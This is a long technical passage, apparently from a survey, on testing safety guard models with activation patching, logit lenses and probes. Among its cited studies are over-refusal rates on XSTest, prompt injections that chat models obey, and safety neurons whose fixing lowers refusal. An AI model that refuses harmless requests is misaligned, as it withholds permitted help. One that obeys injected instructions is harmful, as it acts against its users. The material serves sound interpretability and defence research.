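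Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) created *XSTest* to measure how often chat models refuse harmless requests. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe contrasts made by minimally editing them. For example, "Kill a Python process" has the contrast "kill a person". Llama 2 with Meta's original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, and GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Those models are now out of date, but *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a framework for adapting safety classification to new policies, still uses the pairs to test whether a system responds to intent or to keywords.

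*XSTest* has ten types of safe prompt, which do not all differ from their unsafe partners in the same way. The homonyms and figures of speech keep an alarming word but change its meaning, while definitions such as "What is armed robbery?" keep the dangerous topic but change what the user wants. A patching study should therefore report these types separately, though each has only 25 safe prompts, and fewer will remain after the researcher drops pairs whose tokens do not align.

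For intent, the closest match is the dataset in *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). It has 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts under instructions to keep the task, specificity and complexity the same, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. Four human annotators agreed that every set they reviewed kept to one topic. The team built the dataset to evaluate chat models' answers, so the versions do not match word for word, and in most cases a patch would be possible only at the template's tokens or at a few matching phrases.

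Uppaal and colleagues argue for matched sets because malicious and benign prompts drawn independently differ in more than intent. The malicious prompts may be more technical, for instance, or the benign ones easier. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show how much these differences can matter. They trained probes on the final-layer states of general chat models to separate a dataset of malicious requests from a dataset of ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%.

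They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as benign. For two of the datasets, GPT-4o also paraphrased the rewrites to remove the instruction-like form, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts from *XSTest* as malicious. The probes had apparently learned the style of the malicious datasets and some trigger words. These results come from probing chat models, not from patching a guard model, but a patch between two such datasets would transfer the difference in style along with the difference in harm.

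### Keeping only the pairs the guard gets right

Patching studies usually drop the pairs that a model misjudges, which removes the cases where a guard relies too heavily on a word. Suppose head W in the invented guard added 5 to the margin instead of 2. "How can I kill a process?" would then have a margin of +1, the guard would call it unsafe, and the researcher would discard the pair. The more a guard depends on the word, the fewer of these pairs remain. The guard could then appear to judge intent well on average, because the researcher has discarded most of the evidence that it doesn't.

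It is better to analyse the false alarms separately. If a guard flags "kill a process" but allows "stop a process", patching between those two runs can show which attention heads contribute to the mistake.

Whether a verdict counts as a mistake also depends on who labelled the data. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing guards, and gave 27.5% of them a different safe-or-unsafe label. If label changes were independent across prompts, about 53% of pairs would keep both labels. Hand-written contrasts like those in *XSTest* are probably less ambiguous, but researchers should still report whose labels they used and how many pairs they dropped.

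### Controls for a patch that moves the verdict

Even with a well-chosen pair, a change in m may have little to do with harm. Pasting any unfamiliar state into a run can disturb the verdict, and some components matter for nearly everything the model does. A control patch measures how much of the effect would occur for these reasons alone.

One control is to patch other components of the same kind in the same layer. If ten random heads from layer 20 each move the margin as much as the flagged head does, the flag added no information. Control sets should also be the same size as the flagged set, because patching 50 neurons will usually have more effect than patching 5. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, also asks for controls matched in general importance, which are harder to find but help rule out components that would disrupt any task.

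Another control pastes in a state from a prompt with the same label as the base prompt. In the earlier example, a state from the cake run lowers the bomb prompt's margin from +4.0 to +1.2. If a state from a different harmful prompt lowers it to +2.9, then 1.1 of the 2.8 drop comes from pasting in a state from any other prompt, and 1.7 is specific to the benign source. The recovery attributable to the difference in label falls from 0.40 to 0.24.

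Eftekharizadeh makes this subtraction the general rule. To support a claim that a component carries some variable, the researcher measures the effect of the real intervention and subtracts the effect of a control that lacks the variable but otherwise resembles the intervention as closely as the method allows. No control matches exactly, so the researcher should also check and report the remaining differences. If the subtraction leaves almost nothing, the claim is "not established", which is weaker than saying the component plays no part.

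A third control tests the size of the edit. The patch moves the state by the vector from h_base to h_source, so the control moves it by the same distance in a random direction u of length 1:

h_control = h_base + ‖h_source − h_base‖ u.

Outperforming a random direction of the same size rules out that any push of that size would have worked, but it is an easy test to pass. Eftekharizadeh studied whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on a hint that had swayed the answer. In one model, changing the state along a direction that encoded the hint had a clear effect, which exceeded that of a random direction with matched geometry in all three repetitions. But a new direction, fitted by the same procedure with the hint labels shuffled, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

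A likely reason is that fitted directions follow the ways activations normally vary, which later layers are sensitive to, whereas the model rarely uses most random directions. For a guard, the equivalent test is to shuffle the harmful and benign labels, recompute the direction or average to be patched in, and rerun the experiment. The researcher should also record how far each patch moved the state. In a fourth model, one result passed the shuffled-label test, but the real and control edits differed in size, which weakened the result.

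A result can pass all of these controls on one narrow set of prompts, so it also needs testing on harm categories that were not used to choose the component. A researcher might select heads on pairs about weapons and fraud, then measure recovery on pairs about privacy. Eftekharizadeh goes further and divides the data into three parts: one for developing the method, one for fixing choices such as the layer, and one for a single final test. Eftekharizadeh also rules out selecting a layer because the intervention worked there.

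*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) provides a design for testing prompts close to the original. Its "patches" are steering methods that push a chat model towards refusing, not swaps between two runs, but the test set could serve for both. For each harmful prompt, the researchers generated 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and added five benign prompts with the same structure and five with the same alarming words. Some steering methods barely changed the models' scores on a general knowledge test but made them refuse many of the benign prompts. In a guard, patching a head that responds to harmful intent should have a similar effect on all 19 variants, and little effect between two of the benign prompts.

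### Testing many components at once

When many components are tested, some will pass by chance. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) calculates that about three of 60 tests at a significance level of 0.05 will look significant even if no effect is real. Llama Guard has 1,024 heads, so a sweep at that level would flag about 51 even if none mattered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a well-known neuroscience study in which researchers used a brain scan of a dead salmon to argue for correcting for multiple comparisons.

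The strict remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,024 heads and a significance level of 0.05, each head would need a p-value below about 0.00005. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05k/N, and accepts the first k heads. If 40 heads pass, the cutoff is about 0.002. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false positive, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted heads to 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice for a search, provided someone retests the accepted heads on new prompts.

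The 5% is an average over repeated experiments, so a particular list can contain more false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) is imprecise about this when it suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of its 129 discoveries are false. The paper applies false-discovery control to features, directions that a second network extracts from a model's activations, and tests them against labelled data. Its discoveries are therefore associations, and patching would be needed to show whether each feature affects the output.

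Corrections of this kind also assume that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that people often watch results as they arrive, or steer sampling towards suspected failures, and then report a single number. Asiaee proposes confidence intervals that stay valid under both practices.

### Safety neurons in ten vision-language models

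*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* combines several of these controls. It studies refusals by ten vision-language chat models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, rather than guard verdicts. It looks for individual neurons that cause a model to refuse harmful requests, but each model has about a million candidates, too many to patch one by one.

The team used linear probes to narrow down the candidate neurons. They ran 900 harmful queries from three datasets and 900 safe ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, through each model, and kept the harmful queries that it refused and the safe ones that it answered. For each layer and type of component, they trained a probe on the activations at the last input token. They scored each neuron by how strongly its activation differed between the two groups, and gave the score the sign of the neuron's probe weight. They kept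 neurons whose scores were more than three standard deviations from their layer's mean, which left 1,800 to 2,300 per model.

The team patched the 500 highest-ranked neurons, replacing each one's activation on 250 harmful queries with its average over safe queries. They measured how much this lowered the probability that the reply would open with a refusal, using the first tokens of 17 common refusal phrases. They did the same to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, drawn from the same mix of layers. A candidate passed if patching it lowered the refusal probability, its effect differed significantly from the controls after Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 0.05, and the effect had the sign that the probe predicted.

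The team then fixed all the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and repeated the procedure twice, because backup neurons may compensate only once the main ones are disabled. The first round found only 38% to 78% of each model's eventual total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds confirmed 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

Between 48 and 130 neurons survived in each of the ten models, with a mean of 88. That is about 4% of the neurons the probe retained and less than 0.01% of all candidates. The 4% understates the probe's accuracy because most of the retained neurons were never patched. In the first round, which patched the 500 neurons the probe ranked highest, an average of 54 (11%) passed. The rest had no detectable effect individually.

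Fixing all the confirmed neurons together lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out queries from the original datasets, and by 2 to 21 points on a different dataset. Scores on the general knowledge test MMLU changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models the team tested, so the intervention had not simply broken the models.

It is less certain what these neurons control. In Gemma-4-31B, on the other dataset, the rate of standard refusal phrases fell by 23.5 points, but the rate of refusals as judged by GPT-4o fell by only 2 points. Because the patching stage scored the opening tokens, it could not separate the decision to refuse from the tendency to start with "I cannot".

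The team labelled queries by the model's behaviour so that the probe would not learn to detect harmful content. But they discarded harmful queries that the model answered and safe ones that it refused, so refusal and harmful content coincide exactly in the remaining data. The probe could have learned to detect refusal, harmful content, or the difference in style between Alpaca and the harmful datasets.

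Some of the contrast between candidate and control neurons may reflect the size of the edit. The probe selected candidates whose activations differ strongly between harmful and safe queries, so replacing a candidate's activation with its safe average changes it a lot. A typical control neuron's activation differs less between the two, so the same replacement hardly changes it. Changing each control neuron's activation by a comparable amount would test this.

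The team ran the same search with harmful images and a fixed neutral question, and confirmed only 0 to 9 neurons per model. In the eight models that had any, holding these neurons fixed lowered refusal by 2.8 to 40 points on held-out images from the same collection. On a different set of images, the change was under 4 points in seven of the eight. The neurons had passed the control comparison and the correction for multiple testing, so it took a test on new images to show how narrow their effect was. One dataset had supplied 82.5% of the harmful images in the search, and the neurons may have responded to something peculiar to that dataset.

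The study also removed whole directions from the state, with random directions as a control. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the 50 directions that best separated harmful from safe images lowered the rate of refusal phrases by 53 points. Removing 50 random directions lowered it by 25 points, so nearly half of the effect could be produced without any information about harm.

### Controls in a study of injected instructions

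In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied chat models that follow an instruction an attacker has placed in their input. They tested five models, mainly Qwen3-4B. In runs where the model complied, they replaced the state at the last prompt token with the average state from runs where it resisted, and counted how often the model then resisted. On Qwen3-4B, this flip rate stayed low through layer 18 of 36 and peaked at 91.7% at layer 24.

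The most informative control used prompts that the model sometimes complied with and sometimes resisted across several sampled replies. Without a patch, it resisted with a probability of 0.57. Patching in the average resisting state at layer 24 raised this to 0.93, and a resisting state with matched content raised it to 0.87. The average complying state left it at 0.54. Random noise of equal norm lowered it to 0.15, a larger shift than the resisting states caused, so noise would have looked like the stronger intervention if the team had only counted changes in behaviour.

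When they also restricted the patch to eight directions fitted to the resisting states, the flip rate was 85.7%. Eight random directions with the same energy gave 38.1%, so the fitted directions matter, though the random ones had over two fifths as much effect.

The remaining controls test attacks and datasets beyond the original ones.

| Attacks | Layer | Resisting average | Random noise | Other averages |
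|---|---|---|---|---|
| disguised, with the average from undisguised attacks | 30 | 96.5% | 0.0% | benign 42.1%, complying 0.0% |
| two public datasets, pooled | 24 | 12.2% | 1.1% | complying 3.3% |
| BIPIA (public dataset) | 24 | 69.6% | 13.0% | |
| BIPIA | 36 | 60.9% | 60.9% | |
| Gandalf (public dataset) | 24 | 65.9% | 31.8% | |
| hidden in retrieved documents | 36 | 43.3% | 43.3% | complying 43.3%, benign 30.0% |

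The raw flip rates would be misleading without the controls. On BIPIA, the flip rate is almost as high at the last layer as at layer 24, but noise flips verdicts just as often at the last layer, so only layer 24 gives evidence of a specific effect. For the disguised attacks, patching in the benign average flips 42.1% of runs, so part of the effect comes from patching in any state without an attack.

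For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, the resisting average did no better than noise or the complying average. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the source states. The documents covered 300 topics, so the average mostly reflected differences in topic, which obscured the difference between complying and resisting. In a separate pilot, they pasted in a source state from direct attacks and flipped 95.5% of 44 runs at layer 24, compared with 15.9% for the pilot's own average. This result supports their explanation, although they reported no comparison with noise for it.

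They identified layer 24 by looking for the largest effect, the practice Eftekharizadeh warns against. The public datasets are a partial check, because the flip rate peaked at layer 24 on all of them. On the pooled pair, though, layer 24 produced 11 flips in 90 runs, compared with 9 at each later layer they tested. BIPIA provided only 23 runs. There is fairly strong evidence for a late effect in Qwen3-4B, but much weaker evidence for layer 24 specifically.

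## Residual-stream patches as a test of the logit lens and linear probes

The logit lens and linear probes both lead to claims about where in a guard the verdict appears, for example that it is present by layer 20 at the last token. Patching the residual stream at that layer and position tests whether the verdict also depends on the state there.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The final state at a position is the state after some earlier layer plus everything that later layers add. Write h(l) for the state after layer l, u(k) for what layer k adds, L for the last layer, "norm" for the model's final normalization and U for the unembedding matrix. Then

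logits = U norm[h(l) + u(l+1) + … + u(L)].

The logit lens drops the later additions:

lens logits at layer l = U norm[h(l)].

For a guard, the useful quantity is the lens margin, the lens logit of "unsafe" minus that of "safe". After the last layer, the lens has no layers left to skip, so the lens margin equals m.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. In GPT-2, the lens predictions often came close to the final one long before the last layer. But in a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", while the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The model must have carried information about the word through the earlier layers in some other form. The post points out that a model could even rotate its states at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then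 produce nonsense.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, also found that in two other general models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top lens prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens is also biased towards some tokens regardless of the text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers, whereas the same measure gave only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. If the lens is biased towards "unsafe" at layer 15 of a guard, a positive lens margin there is weak evidence about the prompt. Comparing the lens margins of a harmful and a benign prompt at the same layer is safer, since a constant bias mostly cancels out.

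Their tuned lens corrects the state before applying the logit lens:

tuned lens at layer l = logit lens applied to A(l) h(l) + b(l).

The vector b(l) stands in for what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix A(l) adjusts for changes in how the model represents features from layer to layer. The team fitted both to match the lens output to the model's final output as closely as possible. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the final output better.

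A lens trained on a base model may also work on a guard fine-tuned from it. On one set of conversations, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B did about as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. But fine-tuning for classification might change the relevant states more than fine-tuning for chat does.

Fitting the lens adds a risk, because the lens can learn to use anything in the state that predicts the final output. If a researcher trains it on a guard's prompts and the word "bomb" usually leads to "unsafe", the lens may turn any trace of the word into "unsafe", even at layers where the guard ignores that trace. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by removing from the model's own states the directions that most influence the tuned lens. These directions also tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output. That supports the method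 in general, but each lens result still needs its own test.

### How a reading and a patch can disagree

An invented guard shows how the logit lens can detect "unsafe" in a state where the verdict does not depend on it, yet fail to detect it in a state where the verdict does. From layer 5 onwards, the state at the word "bomb" or "cake" contains a coordinate c, which is 1 if the user wants help with a weapon and 0 otherwise. This coordinate is perpendicular to the margin direction, so it does not affect the lens margin. At the readout position, layer 5 writes an early guess v along the margin direction, +2 for the bomb prompt and −2 for the cake prompt. In layer 20, a head copies c to the readout position, and the feed-forward block adds 6c − 3 − v to the margin. This cancels the guess and leaves +3 for the bomb prompt and −3 for the cake prompt. The table leaves out normalization.

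| State | Lens margin, bomb and cake | Probe accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| after layer 10, at "bomb"/"cake" | 0 and 0 | 100% | 1 |
| after layer 10, readout position | +2 and −2 | 100% | 0 |
| after layer 25, at "bomb"/"cake" | 0 and 0 | 100% | 0 |
| after layer 25, readout position | +3 and −3 | 100% | 1 |

After layer 10, the lens already gives the right verdict at the readout position, but a patch there has no effect because layer 20 discards this early verdict. At the word, the lens shows nothing, yet a patch transfers the whole verdict. By layer 25, the word's state still contains c, but patching it no longer changes the verdict because the readout position has its own copy. A probe separates the two prompts perfectly in all four places.

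*MicroLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a language model answering questions that require an intermediate fact, such as which state Dallas is in. "Texas" was readable at the word "Dallas" from layer 7, and swapping it there redirected the answer 92–98% of the time. In later layers, "Texas" was just as readable at the last token, but swapping it there almost never changed the answer.

The same paper compares the logit lens with a newer one, the J-lens, which showed the intermediate fact at layer 7 instead of layer 22. The layer at which a verdict "first appears" therefore depends on the choice of lens. The lens that showed a fact earliest was also not always the best guide for an intervention. Edits along the logit lens's direction could change a token's output from layers 6–8, while edits along the J-lens's direction could do so only from layers 22–30. However, the J-lens's direction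 worked for changing the information later tokens received from a position, and the logit lens's did not.

The size of a change in the lens readout is also a poor measure of a component's influence on the model's answer. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), patches to three components moved a lens readout by 1.83, 1.68 and 1.63, but moved the margin between two answers by 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35. In one layer, patching the attention output clearly shifted the lens readout towards the source prompt's language, but switched the model to the predicted answer in only 1 of 80 pairs. Patching the whole residual stream at the same layer and positions switched it in 29 of 80.

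### Linear probes and their controls

A probe can find information that the lens misses, because it is fitted to the states at each layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probes with patches in vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the states at the object positions changed the predicted count, although probes could barely recover the count from those states. In the final layers, probes at the same positions were over 90% accurate, but patching the states there had no effect.

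Earlier researchers mostly worried that a probe might memorize its training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, describes the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. In a control task, the researcher assigns each word type a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and it may succeed mostly by memorizing words. Pimentel and colleagues questioned the validity of this framework in 2020. Even high selectivity does not show that the guard model uses the information the probe reads.

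*Amnesic Probing* (2020) measured the effect on behaviour instead. The method fits a linear classifier for a property, removes the direction w it found from the state,

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w,

and repeats this until a linear classifier can no longer find the property. If the model's predictions get worse, they depended on something in the removed directions. Combining this with a control task is difficult. Removing random word labels also removes the model's ability to tell words apart, so its word predictions get worse for a reason that has nothing to do with the property under study. Removal is also a form of deletion, so for a guard it answers a different question from a paired patch.

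A direction can also separate two groups of examples without affecting the model's output. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish cases in which an error in a model's written reasoning carried over to its answer from cases in which it did not. The error rate stayed flat over 4,356 generations when the state was pushed along the probe's direction at layer 21, at strengths from −10 to +10. Pushes in a random direction had no effect either, so the edits may have been too weak. An intervention known to change the answers at the same layer would have been a helpful comparison.

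In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of eight general language models to separate safe from unsafe text. For texts that a probe had correctly labelled unsafe, they subtracted α times the probe's unit direction from the activation and gave the result back to the same probe. Nearly all the labels flipped at values of α below 4, while random directions flipped almost none. The paper concludes that the direction is causally involved in the model's decisions, but this causal test measured only the probe's output, not the model's.

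The result follows from the probe's formula. If the probe's score is f(x) = w·x + b, the altered activation x′ scores

f(x′) = f(x) − α‖w‖.

Every "unsafe" label must flip once α is large enough. A random unit direction changes the score much less, typically by about α‖w‖/45 in a space with 2,000 dimensions. The language model's later layers never process the altered activation, so the experiment doesn't test the effect on the model's own output. That test would require putting the altered activation back into the model and measuring m.

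The probes may still be good classifiers. On finance prompts they reached an average F1 of 0.99 with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.875 for the best dedicated guard tested, though the probes had the advantage of 500 training examples from each domain. If a developer deploys such a probe as the guard, its score is the verdict, and a researcher can patch states in earlier layers and measure how the score changes.

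### Two regions of a patching grid that light up by construction

A patching grid has one row per layer and one column per position. Each cell shows the recovery from pasting in the source run's state at that layer and position, so it is directly comparable to the lens margin or probe accuracy for the same cell. However, some cells will almost inevitably show high recovery, whatever the model does in between.

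Patching the changed token gives high recovery in the early layers. If two prompts differ in one token, replacing that token's embedding before the first layer is the same as giving the model the other prompt, so recovery is exactly 1. Recovery tends to stay high after one or two layers because the other positions have usually taken in only part of the original token's information. Bright cells for this token in the early layers mainly confirm that the prompts differ there.

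Recovery at the readout position is high in the late layers because little computation remains that could undo the patch. After the last layer, the state there fully determines m, so recovery is again exactly 1. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) reports that in Shieldstral, a dedicated guard with 26 layers, patching the final position at any layer from 20 onwards flipped at least 99% of verdicts. This result shows only that the verdict is read out from that position.

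The rest of the grid is more informative. It shows at which layer the changed token loses its influence, at which layer the readout position gains it, and whether any positions in between matter. If neither the changed token nor the readout position has much effect when patched at a given layer, some of the positions in between must matter there. This is because, in a causal decoder, patching in the source states at every position from the first difference to the end of the prompt, within one layer, gives a recovery of exactly 1. If no single position at that layer has much effect, the relevant information must be at several positions, and the researcher should patch groups of them together. In Llama Guard, the template tokens after the conversation would be a sensible first group.

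Suppose the logit lens shows "unsafe" at the readout position from layer 12 onward, but patching that position doesn't change the verdict until layer 22. The readout position may contain an early guess at layer 12, but the final verdict still depends on information elsewhere. If patching at the user's words changes the verdict up to layer 21, that information probably comes from those words.

A full patch replaces the entire state, so a bright cell does not confirm that the lens or probe found the right feature. In the invented guard, suppose c were also at the readout position after layer 10. The full patch would then give a recovery of 1 and the lens would show the right verdict, even though the lens was detecting v and the verdict depended on c. Testing the feature itself means changing only the direction the lens or probe uses, which is more prone to error than replacing a whole state.

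### Patches and probes on SSU-Bench

In October 2026, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues released SSU-Bench, which allows this kind of comparison for safety verdicts. It contains 57 text pairs and 60 image pairs. Every image and prompt is harmless on its own, but some combinations are unsafe. In the text pairs, only the prompt changes, for example from "Can I plug my computer in here?" to "Can I plug my finger in here?". The image pairs keep the question, such as "Can I swim here now?", and change part of the picture. Two annotators had to agree on the labels of every pair.

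The three general vision-language models had to answer "Yes" for safe and "No" for unsafe. On text pairs, positions were patched one at a time, from the changed token to the last token. On image pairs, the patch covered the visual tokens for the edited region, the most important word in the prompt, or the last token.

Text and image pairs both produced the two bright regions. On text pairs, recovery at the changed token began near 1 and fell to about 0, while recovery at the last token rose from near 0 towards 1 around the same layers. Positions in between had much smaller average effects. On image pairs, patching the edited part of the image also worked only in earlier layers, and patching the critical word had little effect.

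Early recovery from the edited region was usually below 1. The guarantee for changed tokens does not apply here, because patching the region left part of the difference in place. In 46 of the 60 image pairs, pixels outside the marked region also differed.

The team defined the handoff layer as the first layer, counting from 0, where the average recovery from benign-into-harmful patches at the last token exceeds 0.5. The table also gives the corresponding layer for harmful-into-benign patches. Eligible pairs are those left after the team's filtering.

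| Pairs | Model (layers) | Eligible pairs | Handoff, benign into harmful | Same threshold, harmful into benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Qwen2.5-VL-32B (64) | 36 of 57 | 45 | 45 |
| Text | InternVL3-8B (28) | 32 of 57 | 19 | 19 |
| Text | Gemma-3-12B (48) | 26 of 57 | 26 | 25 |
| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-32B (64) | 25 of 60 | 44 | 45 |
| Image | InternVL3-8B (28) | 15 of 60 | 18 | 20 |
| Image | Gemma-3-12B (48) | 25 of 60 | 26 | 25 |

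The two directions agree to within two layers, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one kind of patch damaging the model. The exact layers are less certain, because recovery on Gemma's text pairs was 0.496 at layer 25, just short of the threshold, and 0.813 at layer 26. The InternVL3-8B result on images is also an average over only 15 pairs.

The team then tested whether a probe could predict the verdict from the unpatched state at the last token. For each pair, they averaged the difference between the safe and unsafe states over all the other pairs, then scored the two held-out inputs by how far their states lay along the direction of that average. They used all 57 text pairs and 60 image pairs, including those the models misjudged.

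They measured the probe by its AUC, the chance that an input from the safe group scores higher than one from the unsafe group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They grouped the inputs once by the model's own verdict and once by the true label.

| Pairs | Model | First layer with AUC above 0.9 for the verdict | AUC for the verdict, at the handoff | AUC for the true label, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
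| Text | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 42 | 0.997 | 0.94 |
| Text | InternVL3-8B | 18 | 0.982 | 0.92 |
| Text | Gemma-3-12B | 21 | 1.000 | 0.84 |
| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 0.979 | 0.82 |
| Image | InternVL3-8B | 18 | 0.940 | 0.75 |
| Image | Gemma-3-12B | 20 | 0.995 | 0.78 |

In all six cases, the probe predicted the model's verdict better than it predicted the true label, even though the team had used the true labels to find its direction. When a model misjudged an input, the state at the last token tended to resemble those of inputs with the verdict the model gave. An accurate probe of this kind shows what a model is about to answer, which may be wrong. The difference is easy to miss in a study that keeps only correctly judged pairs, because their verdicts and labels match. A correct judgement might still exist in a part of the model that this probe was not applied to.

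The verdict was readable at earlier layers than those where patching the last token had much effect. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B on image pairs, the probe's AUC passed 0.9 at layer 40, but recovery was only 0.086 at layer 43. The last token probably already held an early version of the verdict while later layers were still drawing on evidence from other positions. Some of the gap may also come from the measures. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so small but consistent differences can produce a high AUC, while recovery based on probability understates small changes in m. The probe and the patches also used different sets of pairs.

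The team compared the probe with random directions as a control, giving each direction the sign that produced the higher AUC. At the handoff layer, the median random direction had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.73. On text pairs, the cutoff for the top 2.5% of random directions was 0.87 to 0.93, so an AUC of 0.9 is not a very demanding threshold. The probe's AUC at the handoff was higher than that in every case.

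The team also tested the averaged direction causally by adding it to the state at the last token and letting the model continue. This shifted the verdict at roughly the same layers as the full patches, and by a similar amount on text pairs. Unlike Ermellino and colleagues' test, this one measures the model's own answer. The direction came entirely from other pairs, so the result also suggests that different examples share some component related to the verdict. On image pairs the intervention sometimes overshot, particularly in InternVL3-8B. The team used the random directions as a control only for the probe, so it is unclear how much of the shift in the verdict would have occurred with a different vector of the same size.

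A comparison between models gave weaker evidence. From around the handoff onwards, pairs that moved one model's last-token state in similar ways tended to do so in the other models too. This tendency was stronger than when the team shuffled the pairs. But on text pairs, the early layers also showed this similarity between models, so it may partly reflect how the models respond to particular words.

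The study gives good evidence that in these three models the last token starts to determine the verdict somewhere past the middle of the network. It used a small dataset and two fixed classification instructions, so it is hard to say whether dedicated guards would show the same pattern. A guard with a long policy in its prompt has more text to compare, so its intermediate token positions might matter more.

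### Patches after a logit-lens finding about forbidden words

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used the logit lens to find candidate layers and then patched them. The paper studies cases where a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, disobeys instructions such as "do not use the word Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The model gives a one-word answer at a fixed position, much as a guard model does, although these answers are neither safety verdicts nor refusals. The model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word on 624 of 2,500 prompts.

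According to the lens, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21 of the model's 28 layers (numbered 0 to 27), then rose. With the instruction present, it peaked around layer 25 and fell again when the model followed the instruction, but kept rising when the model failed. On prompts where the model strongly favoured the word without the instruction, the final probability was 0.22 for successes and 0.86 for failures. This suggested that layers 22 to 27 determine whether the instruction works.

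Rana tested this on 250 prompts, half successes and half failures. The base run included the instruction and the source run did not, so the two prompts differed in length. Rana therefore patched only the position that produces the answer, which has the same role in both. The table shows the average change in the forbidden word's probability when the patch replaced the residual-stream state after one layer.

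| Prompts | Layers 0–17 | Layers 18–19 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | less than 0.01 either way | +0.01 to +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Failures | less than 0.01 either way | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

The effect at layer 27 is guaranteed, because replacing the final state at this position restores the output of the run without the instruction. For successes, this effect is +0.38, the average gap between the two unpatched runs. Dividing the effects at other layers by this gap gives a recovery of about 0.63 at layer 26 and at most 0.18 at any earlier layer. This fits the logit lens results, which also showed the suppression appearing at the very end. When the patch came earlier, later layers could still use the instruction at other positions to suppress the word.

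For failures, the patch lowered the forbidden word's probability, so on average the instruction had made the word more likely. At layers 20 and 21, patching already lowered the probability by at least 0.05, more than a third of the full gap, although the lens still showed almost nothing. The state was therefore affecting the answer before the lens could show it. These averages combine prompts where the instruction raised the word's probability with prompts where it lowered it. Measuring recovery separately for each group would show whether both effects begin at the same layer.

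Rana also split the final logit into the amount each component added directly. On prompts where the model strongly favoured the forbidden word, the feed-forward block in layer 27 added 12.4 to its logit in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention in that layer subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. These figures suggest that the feed-forward block accounts for more of the difference between failures and successes than attention does, but Rana did not test this causally by patching feed-forward outputs. Patching the attention output of any single layer changed the probability by at most 0.10.

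In the first version of the paper, the lens code mistakenly applied the final normalization twice at the last layer, and the patching code reused a stored state that earlier patches had modified. Rana corrected the code, reran all the experiments, and added checks that the lens at the last layer reproduces the model's output and that a run with no patch reproduces the original probability.

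## Attention-head patches as a test of attention maps

The information that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced from the changed word to the last token must have gone through attention heads, because only they move information between positions. An attention map can suggest which heads to look at, but it doesn't show what information a head takes from the positions it reads. A head at a guard's readout position could put 70% of its weight on "bomb" without passing on the information that drives the verdict.

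### What a head adds to the residual stream

A head computes a query q from the state at its own position i, and a key k and a value v from the state at every position j up to i. The match between query and key sets the attention weight,

a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σₙ exp(q(i)·k(n)/√d),

where d is the number of entries in a key. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head takes the weighted sum of the values, and its output matrix W maps the result into the residual stream:

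head's contribution at i = W Σⱼ a(i, j) v(j).

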